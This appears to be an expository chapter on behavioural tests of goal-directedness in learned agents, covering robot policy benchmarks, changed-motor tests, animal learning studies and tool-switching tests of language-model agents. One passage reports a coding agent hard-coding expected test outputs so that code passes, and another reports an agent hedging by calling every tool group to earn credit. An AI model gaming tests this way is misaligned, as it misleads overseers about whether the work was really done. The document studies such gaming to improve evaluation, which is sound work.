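A benchmark's total score can hide all of this. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, November 2026) splits the LIBERO-PRO scores by whether the change leaves the old movements usable. The table shows mean success in per cent. For models that reported results with changed surroundings, the total includes those results too.

| Model | Total | Changed appearance or wording | Changed positions or task |
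|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 52 | 95 | 0 |
| π0 | 44 | 90 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 53 | 96 | 11 |
| X-VLA | 46 | 88 | 4 |
| RageVLA | 72 | 83 | 55 |

OpenVLA never succeeded when objects changed places or the task changed, even though its total of 52% looks like moderate robustness. Singh and Kanjilal explain that a policy can pass the appearance and wording tests by replaying its training movements. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) likewise note that copying training movements fails under the position and task changes, and they report results only for those two.

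Singh and Kanjilal attribute the replay to the training data. Because the demonstrations of a task use almost the same layout every time, training does not require a policy to distinguish an object from its usual position. For their own model, RageVLA, they cut each demonstration into phases, such as approaching or grasping a bottle. They moved and rotated the bottle, and transformed the recorded hand movements so that the hand moved the same way relative to it. They simulated the new movements and kept the ones that completed the task, which gave 132,610 training runs with nearly every object in a new place.

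They also changed what the policy receives. One part of RageVLA turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, and another part uses the list, along with other inputs, to choose actions. To compare this model with π0.5, they moved the object to be picked up by increasing distances along one axis of the table:

| Distance moved | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% |
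| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% |

Testing several distances is more informative than testing only one. At 7 centimetres π0.5 does nearly as well as RageVLA, and only the larger distances show how much π0.5 depends on the usual position. RageVLA was weaker along the other axis, where its success rate fell to 49.5% at 28 centimetres.

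Success in new layouts could still come from stored movements that happen to fit, so Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in the object list given to the policy and left the camera images unchanged. In the original layouts, where replaying an old movement would work best, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A policy that used the camera image to pick a stored movement would have been unaffected. RageVLA's actions therefore depend on the positions it receives, but the result does not show how the network uses them, in particular whether it compares the hand's position with the object's.

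The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from the varied data, since Singh and Kanjilal changed the data and the inputs together. Fei and colleagues changed mainly the data, training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied runs. They compared the result with a version trained on all four standard suites. The largest gain was with a moved camera, which requires no new route, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success rose less with a new arm pose, from 21.7% to 30.3%, and with a changed layout, from 68.7% to 77.6%.

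### Passing on stored routes

A policy trained on many routes may pass the test because it has stored enough of them. For example, an arm might memorise one movement for every 10 centimetres of starting position along a table edge, and always replay the one whose start is nearest. If it starts 3 centimetres from the nearest stored position, it misses the cup by 3 centimetres. If the gripper tolerates an error of up to 2 centimetres, the arm succeeds from 40% of starting positions. With stored positions only 4 centimetres apart, it succeeds from every position, as a perfect controller would.

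The final error still reveals a policy that replays the nearest stored movement. As the starting position changes, the error repeatedly rises from zero at one stored start to 2 centimetres between starts, then falls back to zero at the next. There is no reason to expect a controller's error to follow the spacing of the training data. The tester should therefore record how far the hand ends up from the object and compare that with the distance between the test layout and the nearest training layout. A policy that blends neighbouring movements smoothly will not show this repeating pattern, but its errors should grow where the training examples are sparse.

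This concern applies to RageVLA, although its average error in predicting actions was almost the same on new layouts as on its validation data. It was trained on about a thousand runs per task. If a thousand random positions cover a square metre of table, neighbouring ones are roughly 3 centimetres apart, so a new target position is rarely far from an old one. Placing the target in a region with no training positions would be a harder test.

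### Failing for other reasons

An agent that has a goal may still fail because it misjudges where things are. An arm that controls the distance between its hand and a cup will miss if it perceives the cup 10 centimetres from its true position. The appearance control helps to detect this. When only the camera has moved, the arm's old movements still work, so a policy that fails this control has a problem with perception or with turning what it sees into movement. It may fail to reach a moved target for the same reason.

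Researchers have found evidence for both problems. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Afford-VLA*, blame weak policies on a failure to identify where in the image to act. They trained a model to mark that region before choosing an action, and it succeeded in 78.1% of LIBERO-Plus tasks. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, kept the model's image processing unchanged and modified only the action head, the last stage, which produces the commands. The new head first predicts a local direction and then expresses the movement relative to it, instead of in fixed room coordinates. With a new arm pose, their model succeeded in 66.0% of tasks, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. This suggests that a policy can process the image well enough and still fail to produce the right movement from an unfamiliar pose.

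An arm may also head for the right object and hit something on the way. Neither LIBERO-Plus nor LIBERO-PRO has a condition designed to block the usual route, but swapping objects can block it by accident. Xu and colleagues' model did better than π0.5 on average, but on one suite it succeeded in only 23% of the swapped layouts, compared with 38% for π0.5. They report that their model mostly went for the object in the instruction but sometimes failed to avoid obstacles. The controller at the barrier fails in the same way, so a low score here is poor evidence that the arm has no target.

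Some failures are caused by flaws in the test rather than by the policy. When Singh and Kanjilal moved the object by 35 centimetres, it started out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. On the other five, RageVLA succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 44.5% across all ten, while π0.5 still scored zero. They also found that the usual LIBERO-PRO software reads the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes, so a policy may receive the old instruction but be scored on the new one. π0.5 averages 1% on changed tasks on the published leaderboard, but 26% in an independent re-evaluation that supplied the new instructions.

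### Different policies with the same score

Equifinality is a mark of goal-directedness when one agent reaches an outcome by many routes. It also causes a problem for anyone who judges agents by their results, because two agents can reach the same outcome through different processes. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) use the word in this second sense in *Position*. They focus mainly on agents based on language models, and argue that researchers should study such agents as they study animals, by observing and perturbing their behavior.

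In one of their examples, agents have to fix a bug and are scored only on whether the code passes a set of tests. One agent hard-codes the expected outputs for the failing cases. Another finds the cause of the bug and repairs it. Both get full marks, but only the second repair will work on inputs that the tests left out.

They state the problem formally. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and φ(π) the property that the tester cares about, such as its strategy. If two policies A and B exist for which

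M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test adds a further measurement, taken from the agent's course of action, that differs whenever φ differs. In the plus-maze, M is whether the rat finds the food in training, φ is whether it has learned a place or a turn, and the added measurement is the arm it chooses from the opposite start. For a robot, the measurement might be the side on which the arm passes a barrier, or the final error at each starting position.

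The perturbation has to suit the property being tested. Cherep and colleagues describe work by Raffin and others on simulated walking robots, in which simple oscillators that ignore the sensors scored about as well as learned controllers. When the researchers added sensor noise, the learned controllers did much worse and the oscillators' performance didn't change. A tester who equates robustness with goal-directedness would have judged the oscillators more goal-directed, even though they cannot respond to anything. Moving the target would instead favor the learned controllers, since an oscillator cannot detect the change.

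Cherep and colleagues regard the study of a network's internal workings as a complement to behavioural tests. It may be indispensable for determining whether a network contains an error signal, because no behavioural measurement can distinguish a controller from a complete table of habits that produces identical actions.

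## Changing what the agent's actions do

In a test with changed means, the tester alters what the agent's motor commands do but keeps the outcome and the scene the same. This differs from blocking an arm's usual route with a barrier, where each command still moves the arm as before. The tester can make the motors weaker or slower to respond, swap two of them, or make one run backwards. With a learned agent, this takes only a few lines of code between the network and the motors. Nothing looks different until the agent moves, so it can discover the change only from the results of its actions.

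### Running the test

1. Run the agent with normal motors and save its commands.
2. Alter the effect of its actions before a run starts and, in separate runs, partway through.
3. Replay the saved commands through the altered motors.
4. For each change made partway through, continue a copy of the agent from the same moment without the change.
5. Give the agent enough time to learn the new effects, once with its memory intact and once with its memory cleared after every attempt.

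The outcome must still be reachable after the change. The tester can check this by steering the altered robot with a controller written for that robot. The tester should also compare the commands the agent gives in the same situation before and after the change. If they are the same, the agent has coped without changing its rule for choosing actions.

### The cart with a weak, late or reversed motor

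The cart starts at 0, so its error is 10. The controller still uses u = 0.5(10 − x), and the tester changes what the motor does with u. The table gives the remaining error after each step, with a minus sign if the cart has gone past 10.

| System and motor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller, normal | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Controller, half the effect | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
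| Controller, one step late | 10 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Controller, reversed | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 | 50.6 |
| Script, half the effect | 7.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Script, reversed | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

Halving the motor's effect is the same as lowering the controller's multiplier from 0.5 to 0.25. The cart still reaches 10, but more slowly. It would also settle at 10 with any motor less than four times as strong as usual. Reversing the motor makes the multiplier −0.5, so the error grows by half at every step and is about 51 after four steps. If moves take effect one or two steps late, the cart overshoots and then settles, but with a delay of three steps its swings keep growing.

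A plain controller therefore still works when the size of its actions' effects changes, but fails when their sign changes. When the motor is reversed, the error signal still works, but the controller's response to it drives the cart away from the target. An agent that fails this test may therefore still have an error signal.

How the agent fails is more informative. With a reversed motor, the script stops at −10, while the controller's error grows without limit. If the agent's moves keep growing, it is responding to its position, although a habit table with enough entries would produce the same growth.

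To recover, the cart has to find out what its moves do. Suppose it compares each move with the displacement that follows. Its first move is 5, but it ends up at −5, so the motor must be reversed. It now needs to travel 7.5 to halve its error, so it issues a move of −7.5, which takes it to 2.5. The next two moves take it to 6.25 and about 8.1, leaving an error of about 1.9 after four steps.

A symmetric sensorimotor model could learn the same recovery from recordings of this adaptive cart with both kinds of motor. In those recordings, "position 0, move 5, position −5" is followed by "move −7.5". The model predicts that move, the motor carries it out, and the cart turns round. This requires only a good prediction of what follows an unexpected displacement, not a separate target. The model can therefore do better on the test than the plain controller, and a pass is better evidence that the agent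 learns the effects of its actions than that it holds a reference value.

### Chicks in a looking-glass runway

An experiment on chicks closely resembles the cart with a halved or reversed motor. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a movable food cup. Whenever a chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction, half as far for 20 of the chicks and twice as far for the other 20. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the gap shrank by 5 centimetres in the first condition and grew by 10 in the second. Chicks in the second condition therefore had to walk away from the food to reach it.

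Each chick had about a hundred trials over ten days. When the cup moved half as far, chicks reached it on 99% of trials if only the cup moved, and on 94% if their whole visible surroundings moved with it. When the cup moved twice as far, they reached it on 35% and 22% of trials. These chicks moved energetically, and some chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger switched the mechanism off on the last day, all the groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials.

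Hershberger took the chasing to be the runaway behaviour of a feedback loop with its sign reversed, as Powers's theory predicts. According to *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances*, the chicks instead had a Pavlovian bias, a learned reaction to signs of food, which they had to overcome to get the food. The chase alone fits both readings, because a chick that simply ran forward whenever it saw the cup would also drive it away. In a learned agent, the size of the moves would help to tell the two readings apart. A cart that always moves 5 towards its target adds 5 to its error at each step when the motor is reversed, whereas the controller's moves grow with the error.

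One chick in the hardest condition succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall, held its head high and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was directly in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. Hershberger concluded that the chick succeeded by ignoring the sight of the cup and carrying out a fixed pattern of steps, using the tape as a signal to stop. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away as the other chicks did. An agent can thus pass a reversal test by relying less on the feedback that the tester has reversed. To detect this, the tester could move the tape, or its equivalent, and see whether the agent stops in the wrong place.

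### Changing the link or changing the value

Laboratories that study animal learning usually combine tests of the link between action and outcome with tests of the outcome's value. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* defines goal-directed behaviour by an animal's response to both. In *contingency degradation*, an animal first learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter also delivers food when the animal hasn't pressed. In *devaluation*, the experimenter leaves the link between pressing and food unchanged but makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. A goal-directed animal presses less in both cases.

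The tests need different procedures because an animal can learn about a new link only by experiencing it, while a good devaluation test prevents new learning. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats had an hour of free access to one of the two foods they had worked for. They then had ten minutes to choose between the two actions, which no longer produced food. Their choices therefore had to depend on what they already knew about the actions and the foods.

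Devaluation is like changing the cart's target from 10 to 4, and changing the link is like altering its motor. A controller that receives its target as an input adjusts to the new target immediately, but if the tester reverses the motor, it drives the cart ever farther from the target. A script adjusts to neither change. Lesion studies suggest that animals can also lose one of these abilities and keep the other. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that rats with damage to hippocampal structures no longer responded to a degraded link but still responded to devaluation.

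Experimenters can also combine the tests by swapping which action produces which outcome before devaluing one outcome. In *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior*, rats learned that one lever gave a sweet liquid and another gave pellets. They then had five days of training with the outcomes swapped before the experimenters devalued one reward. A rat that has learned the swap should avoid the lever that now produces the devalued reward, while a rat still guided by the old links should avoid the other one. This design would also suit a network, because it tests whether the agent uses what it has learned about the new links to choose an outcome.

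Free rewards can make an animal work less simply because it is sated, so contingency tests need controls. In *Controlling one's world*, marmosets worked for two kinds of juice, and the experimenters degraded the link between work and reward for only one juice. They called the behaviour goal-directed if an animal worked less when the link was degraded than when it was intact. *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior* reports a similar comparison in two strains of rat. The 17 rats of the comparison strain preferred the lever whose link to reward was still intact. The 11 rats of a strain used to model attention deficit hyperactivity disorder showed no clear preference, but the experiment could have missed a small one with so few animals.

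Molinero and colleagues reversed the link between action and reward in people. During training, participants had a 60% chance of a reward if they pressed a key in a given second and no chance otherwise. In the test, pressing still gave a 60% chance, but not pressing gave 90%. Psychologists summarise such a link as the probability of reward with the action minus the probability without it, so it changed from 0.6 to −0.3. To check whether long practice would turn a response into a habit, the researchers had participants practise one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in only 6.

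The first experiment, with 50 people, found no effect of practice. The average response rate fell from 0.90 to 0.38 presses per second for the heavily practised response, and from 0.88 to 0.36 for the other. Two further experiments also found no effect of practice. But participants varied widely, and many kept pressing although it now lowered their earnings. Their judgements of the new link between pressing and earnings also varied widely, so some of those who kept pressing may not have noticed the change.

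Persistence is poor evidence of a habit if the subject never registered the change. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. The rat experimenters guarded against this by offering both foods after the test and measuring how much the rats ate. For a learned agent, the equivalent precaution is to confirm that its inputs contain enough information to reveal the altered effect.

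### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse between two squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the chosen square with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

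0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now the tester changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, with the two slip probabilities exchanged. Choosing left now gives a chance of 0.7. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the new ice should switch to left.

The tester then finds out why the mouse switched. If the tester makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice. If it does stop, this shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. The tester also checks that the mouse stops adapting to the cheese's location when its choice no longer affects where it goes. If it kept adapting, the cause would be something other than the consequences of its choice. A procedure then uses these results to identify which variable is the decision and which is the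 goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available, which trained networks often don't. The answer also depends on which variables the tester includes, so the tester has to think of the right candidate, as in the search for a controlled variable. If the tester leaves the cheese out of the description, for example, the procedure will identify the mouse's position as its goal.

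### One network, several verdicts

Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy from changes made afterwards. The mouse can adapt to new ice only by experiencing it over repeated trials. If the tester changes the ice for a single trial after the mouse has learned its policy, even a very capable mouse will choose wrongly.

On this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, whose weights no longer change.

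The network that computes u = 0.5(10 − x) can therefore receive different verdicts, depending on what the tester allows to change after reversing the motor:

| What can change | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The network keeps its rule and the cart runs away | The network is not an agent |
| The weights, through reward for reaching 10 | The network learns u = −0.5(10 − x) | Network and training together are an agent |
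| The weights, through imitating the old recordings | The network keeps its rule | No adaptation |
| The weights, through imitating an operator who has adapted | The network learns the operator's new rule | The system is an agent if it includes the operator |

The last two rows matter for robot policies that learn from human demonstrations. Retraining on the old demonstrations gives the network no information about the altered motors. New demonstrations can give it a suitable policy, but then the people who made them, rather than the network, have adapted to the change.

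The definition also excludes the plain controller, even though the controller has a reference value and an error signal. Whether a network meets the definition is therefore a separate question from whether it corrects errors. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that tests for goal-directed behaviour should often include that process.

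A network with memory is harder to classify because it can adapt while its weights stay fixed. The rule that turns everything it has sensed so far into an action never changes, but its response to a given current input can change as its memory fills. The network can adapt between trials, as the mouse does, if the tester counts each attempt as a trial and lets the memory carry over, but not if the tester clears the memory after every attempt. A report on an agent should therefore specify what could change during the test.

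### A robot hand with altered physics

OpenAI tested this kind of adaptation with a network that turned a Rubik's Cube in a robot hand. The network had memory and trained in simulations that randomly varied gravity, the size of the cube and other physical properties. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports 10,000 simulated trials in which the network had to flip the cube 50 times. OpenAI kept the network's weights fixed and made a change after the 10th flip and again after the 30th.

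Even when the effects of its actions stayed the same, the network improved during a trial. The average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds from the first flip and settled at about 4 seconds. A plain controller with a weak motor would be just as slow on its fiftieth attempt as on its first, so the improvement suggests that the network was learning about its surroundings. The average includes only trials that reached 50 flips, because the hardest simulations would otherwise have dropped out early and made the network seem to improve.

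Flips slowed and then sped up again both when the researchers erased the network's memory without changing the physics and when they kept its memory but drew new physics at random. The network was more likely to fail after the change in physics, and the researchers suggest that it was still choosing actions that suited the old physics. Outdated knowledge can thus be worse than none, and comparing the two conditions shows how much of the damage it causes.

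In a third condition, the researchers stopped a random joint from moving. Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer as the network adapted. However, the network never did quite as well as in trials where the joint was broken from the start, and in those trials it never did as well as with an intact hand.

The researchers also tested whether the network's memory contained information about the physics. They trained a second network to predict from the memory whether a physical quantity was above or below average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial, but rose to over 80% for the cube's size. For the cube's mass it reached only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass mattered less for the task.

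These experiments are good evidence that a network with fixed weights can learn new effects of its actions within a run. They give much weaker evidence about its goal, because the researchers supplied each subgoal. A symmetric sensorimotor model with memory could also have stored the size of the cube, since this would help it predict the next sensation. None of the changes simply reversed the hand's actions. On the real robot, the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand and tied some of its fingers together. The hand still completed several turns and flips, but the researchers did not measure this.

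### Tools that silently stop working

An agent that works with software can also lose its usual means of reaching a goal. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested language models that scheduled meetings by calling software tools. Three groups of tools did the same job, but only one group worked at any time. The group that worked changed without notice, while the tools' names and descriptions stayed the same. The test adapts a card-sorting task from psychology in which the sorting rule changes without warning.

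Every run began with group A working and changed to group B after turn 15. After turn 40, Ye continued the same saved session with A working again, with the previously useless group C starting to work, or, in the matched control, with B still working. The table shows the percentage of the next 25 turns that each model completed, averaged over 16 runs per model.

| Model | B keeps working | Return to A | Change to C |
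|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |

Every model did worst when it had to switch to tools that had never worked before. However, a turn counts even if the agent calls broken tools alongside a working one, so an agent that called all three groups every time would pass without noticing the change or adapting to it. GPT-5.5 partly relied on this kind of hedging. Only about half its calls went to the working group even in the control runs, and that share fell to a quarter after the change to C.

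The controls also cast doubt on MiMo's apparent recovery when A started working again. MiMo sent 82% of its calls to the working group in those runs, but only 40% in the runs where B kept working. This suggests that it had continued to favour A, the first group that worked, and seemed to recover only because A was working again.

Ye also added an instruction to keep using the tool that last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each run by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two models barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore adapt much better than they did by default. The task was easier than a reversed motor in one respect, because a broken tool returned an explicit failure message, while the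 agent controlling the cart has to infer from the cart's displacement that something is wrong.

### Putting failure into the training signal

A training procedure can also fail to adapt if it gives the network no signal for missing its goal. In goal-conditioned learning, a network receives a goal as an input and learns to reach it. One method treats every run as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended. If a simulated rover sets out for point B and arrives at C, the method stores its actions as a good way to reach C. The network learns from every run, but the method discards the evidence that those actions were a bad way to reach B.

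Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, kept the lesson about C and added one about B. Their network estimates how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. A second network learns from past runs which states lie close together in time, and uses this to judge how close the final state, s_T, came to the original goal, g. The added training loss for the action a_t in state s_t is

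γ^(T−t) × H(estimated chance of reaching g, similarity of s_T to g)

Here H measures disagreement, T is the final step, and the discount factor γ gives earlier actions less weight. If the run ends far from B, training lowers the estimated chance that the run's actions lead to B.

In one experiment, the researchers first trained the networks to move right whatever the goal. The method that learned only from relabelled successes never overcame this bias, because it relabelled every run to the right as a successful example of going right. With the added loss, the network recovered almost completely. In another experiment, the researchers moved the goals without notice to the diagonally opposite room after 20,000 runs, and the new method regained its earlier accuracy with further training.

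Another method also recovered from the rightward bias, without using the added loss or the original goal, by comparing the states in a run with states from other runs. Like the added loss, this comparison gives the network information beyond its own supposed successes.

Zhang and colleagues' method uses its failure signal only in the training loss, so the signal can't correct the agent's next move if the tester reverses the motors after training. The added loss could help only if training continued with the motors reversed, which the researchers did not try. Their closest experiment replaced a small fraction of the agent's chosen actions with random ones during both training and testing. The agent still learned under mild disruption, but there was little improvement when 7.5% of the actions were random.

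## Forcing a wrong action and observing the next one

Suppose a symmetric sensorimotor model is trained on recordings of carts that start at 0 and halve the remaining distance to a target at each step. Some carts head for 10 and others for −10. The model is about to make a first move of 5, towards 10, when the tester replaces it with a move of −5. A controller with a reference value of 10 would then move the cart 7.5 to the right. The model may instead predict a move of −2.5 and continue to −10, because only carts heading for −10 begin with a move of −5 in the recordings.

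A push can take the cart to the same place without this effect. If the tester lets the model make its move of 5 and then pushes the cart back to −5, the model's history still contains a move that only carts heading for 10 make. If the model learned the distance rule, it returns to 10, as the controller does. Forcing an action therefore tests whether the agent's own past actions can change where it is heading. This matters for symmetric models, which predict actions in the same way as sensations and so may also draw conclusions from both in the same way.

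### Running the test

1. Save the agent's state just before it acts, and record the action it prefers.
2. Replace that action with a wrong one, both in the world and in the agent's history.
3. Record the next few actions.
4. Return to the saved state and let the agent take its own action, but push it to where the wrong action would have led.
5. Repeat the test with clearer and vaguer cues about the target, and with several forced actions in a row.

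The motors work normally throughout, unlike in the tests that change what the agent's actions do. The agent's position is the same after the push and after the forced action, so if it corrects its course only after the push, it is responding to its history. An agent with no memory of its past actions can't show this difference, because it can't distinguish a forced action from a push.

### Taking an action as evidence

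In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call the underlying mistake self-delusion. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that include the expert's choice and the contents of the box, but not what the expert knew.

When the model has to choose, it picks each box with probability 1/2. After opening box 1, it predicts with certainty that the box contains a prize, because every box opened in the recordings contained one. This would be a good prediction if the expert had opened the box, since the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. But the model was guessing, so the correct probability is still 1/2.

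Let θ be the hidden situation, a the action and o what the model observes afterwards. A model that takes its action as evidence weights each possible situation by

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle term is the probability that the expert would have taken this action in that situation. A model that treats its action as an *intervention*, a change made from outside, leaves this term out:

P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

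It still learns from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action.

Ortega and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert chooses the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Two models imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. In three runs, the model that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the best arm once, and in another run it chose the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20. The model that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms and favoured the best one by the end of each run.

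The first model kept choosing arm 3 after losing because each losing choice made it more confident that arm 3 was best. Choosing arm 3 multiplies the odds that it is best, compared with any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Winning nothing multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Together, a choice and a loss double the odds.

A network can learn to treat its actions as interventions even if it handles actions and observations as the same kind of symbol. Ortega and colleagues propose a training method in which the network acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden situation reveals what they would have done. The training loss depends on the probability the network gave the expert's action. Because the network's own choices don't depend on the hidden situation during this training, it learns not to infer anything about the situation from those choices.

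Recordings alone are not enough in general. If the network takes a different action from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with the network's action may come from a different hidden situation. Robot policies and language models often start from recordings of people, so they are worth testing for self-delusion.

### A forced step to the left

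The size of the effect depends on how much else the model knows. Suppose a model learned from recordings of people walking along a corridor. Those heading for the right-hand door step right 90% of the time, and those heading for the left-hand door step left 90% of the time. A cue, such as a sign, makes "right" 80% likely. Before the tester intervenes, the model steps right with probability

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

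The tester now forces one step to the left. If the model takes this step as evidence, the probability that it is heading right becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08/0.26, or about 31%

The probability that its next step goes right is then 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.35. If the model treats the step as an intervention, "right" stays at 80% and that probability is 0.74.

With a cue that makes "right" 99.9% likely, the two probabilities are 0.89 and 0.90. A tester who can only count steps could usually tell 0.35 from 0.74 with a few dozen runs, but would need tens of thousands to tell 0.89 from 0.90. The tester therefore has to vary the cue or force several left steps in a row, each of which divides the odds in favour of "right" by nine. The table gives the probability that the next step goes right.

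| Forced left steps | 80% cue, as evidence | 80% cue, as intervention | 99.9% cue, as evidence | 99.9% cue, as intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.90 |

A robot arm that has a clear instruction and can see the cup and the coaster is like the walker with the 99.9% cue. It may correct a single forced movement and still be susceptible to self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect the effect to be negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden situation. A tester could weaken the cue by putting two coasters on the table and giving an instruction that only slightly favours one of them.

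If the agent continues in the forced direction after a weak cue, but did not do so after the matching push, that is good evidence against a reference value that stays fixed regardless of the agent's actions. The agent may still have a goal, because it may now head for the left-hand door as steadily as it would have headed for the right. If the agent corrects the step, it may be a controller, but a symmetric model that learned to treat its actions as interventions would also correct it.

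### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested whether training a model on its own actions removes its self-delusion. They used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches stayed fixed, and those of the other five changed at random from game to game. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, was trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code. It could learn the ten fixed settings but had to guess the other five.

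The researchers did not need to force wrong actions, because the model's guesses were often wrong. They compared the model's predicted chance that the lock would open with the true chance, using a statistic that is zero when the two agree. After training on expert games, the statistic was 1.3863. They then trained the model further on its own games, labelling those that didn't open the lock as failures, and the statistic fell to 0.1773.

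The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining therefore corrected the model's false confidence but could not supply the missing part of the code. The expert recordings were still useful, since a model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

Douglas and colleagues also describe a related problem, in which a model chooses as if a less competent player will make its later moves. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among random players, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, although it would always win after starting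 with a diamond, because it would then choose two more diamonds.

Forcing a good action would reveal this hidden ability. If the tester forces the first choice to be a diamond, the model picks two more diamonds and wins. A tester who only watched its free choices would underestimate the model.

Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects it gradually. At first, it opens with a diamond in one-third of games and wins all of them, but it wins only half of the games it opens with a heart. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of a diamond, and the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many states, actions and steps, if the initial policy gives every action some chance of being chosen.

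They tested this with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses. They told it to imitate winners and set it against an opponent that moved at random. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, with a draw counting as half a win. However, their measure of the gap between the model's winning play and its ordinary play fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The experiment therefore shows better play without showing that the gap closed. This doesn't contradict their proof, which guarantees only that the gap closes in the long run.

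### Errors in a language model's history

A language model writes its answers into the same text it reads, so a tester can force a wrong action by editing an earlier answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) did this with a very simple task. The model has a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that number to a running total.

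Nearly all the models Sinha and colleagues tested got the first turn right, but accuracy fell as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The fall might have come from the growing length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that was wrong. If accuracy at turn 100 is low even after a perfect history, the length of the text is lowering it. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors are lowering it too.

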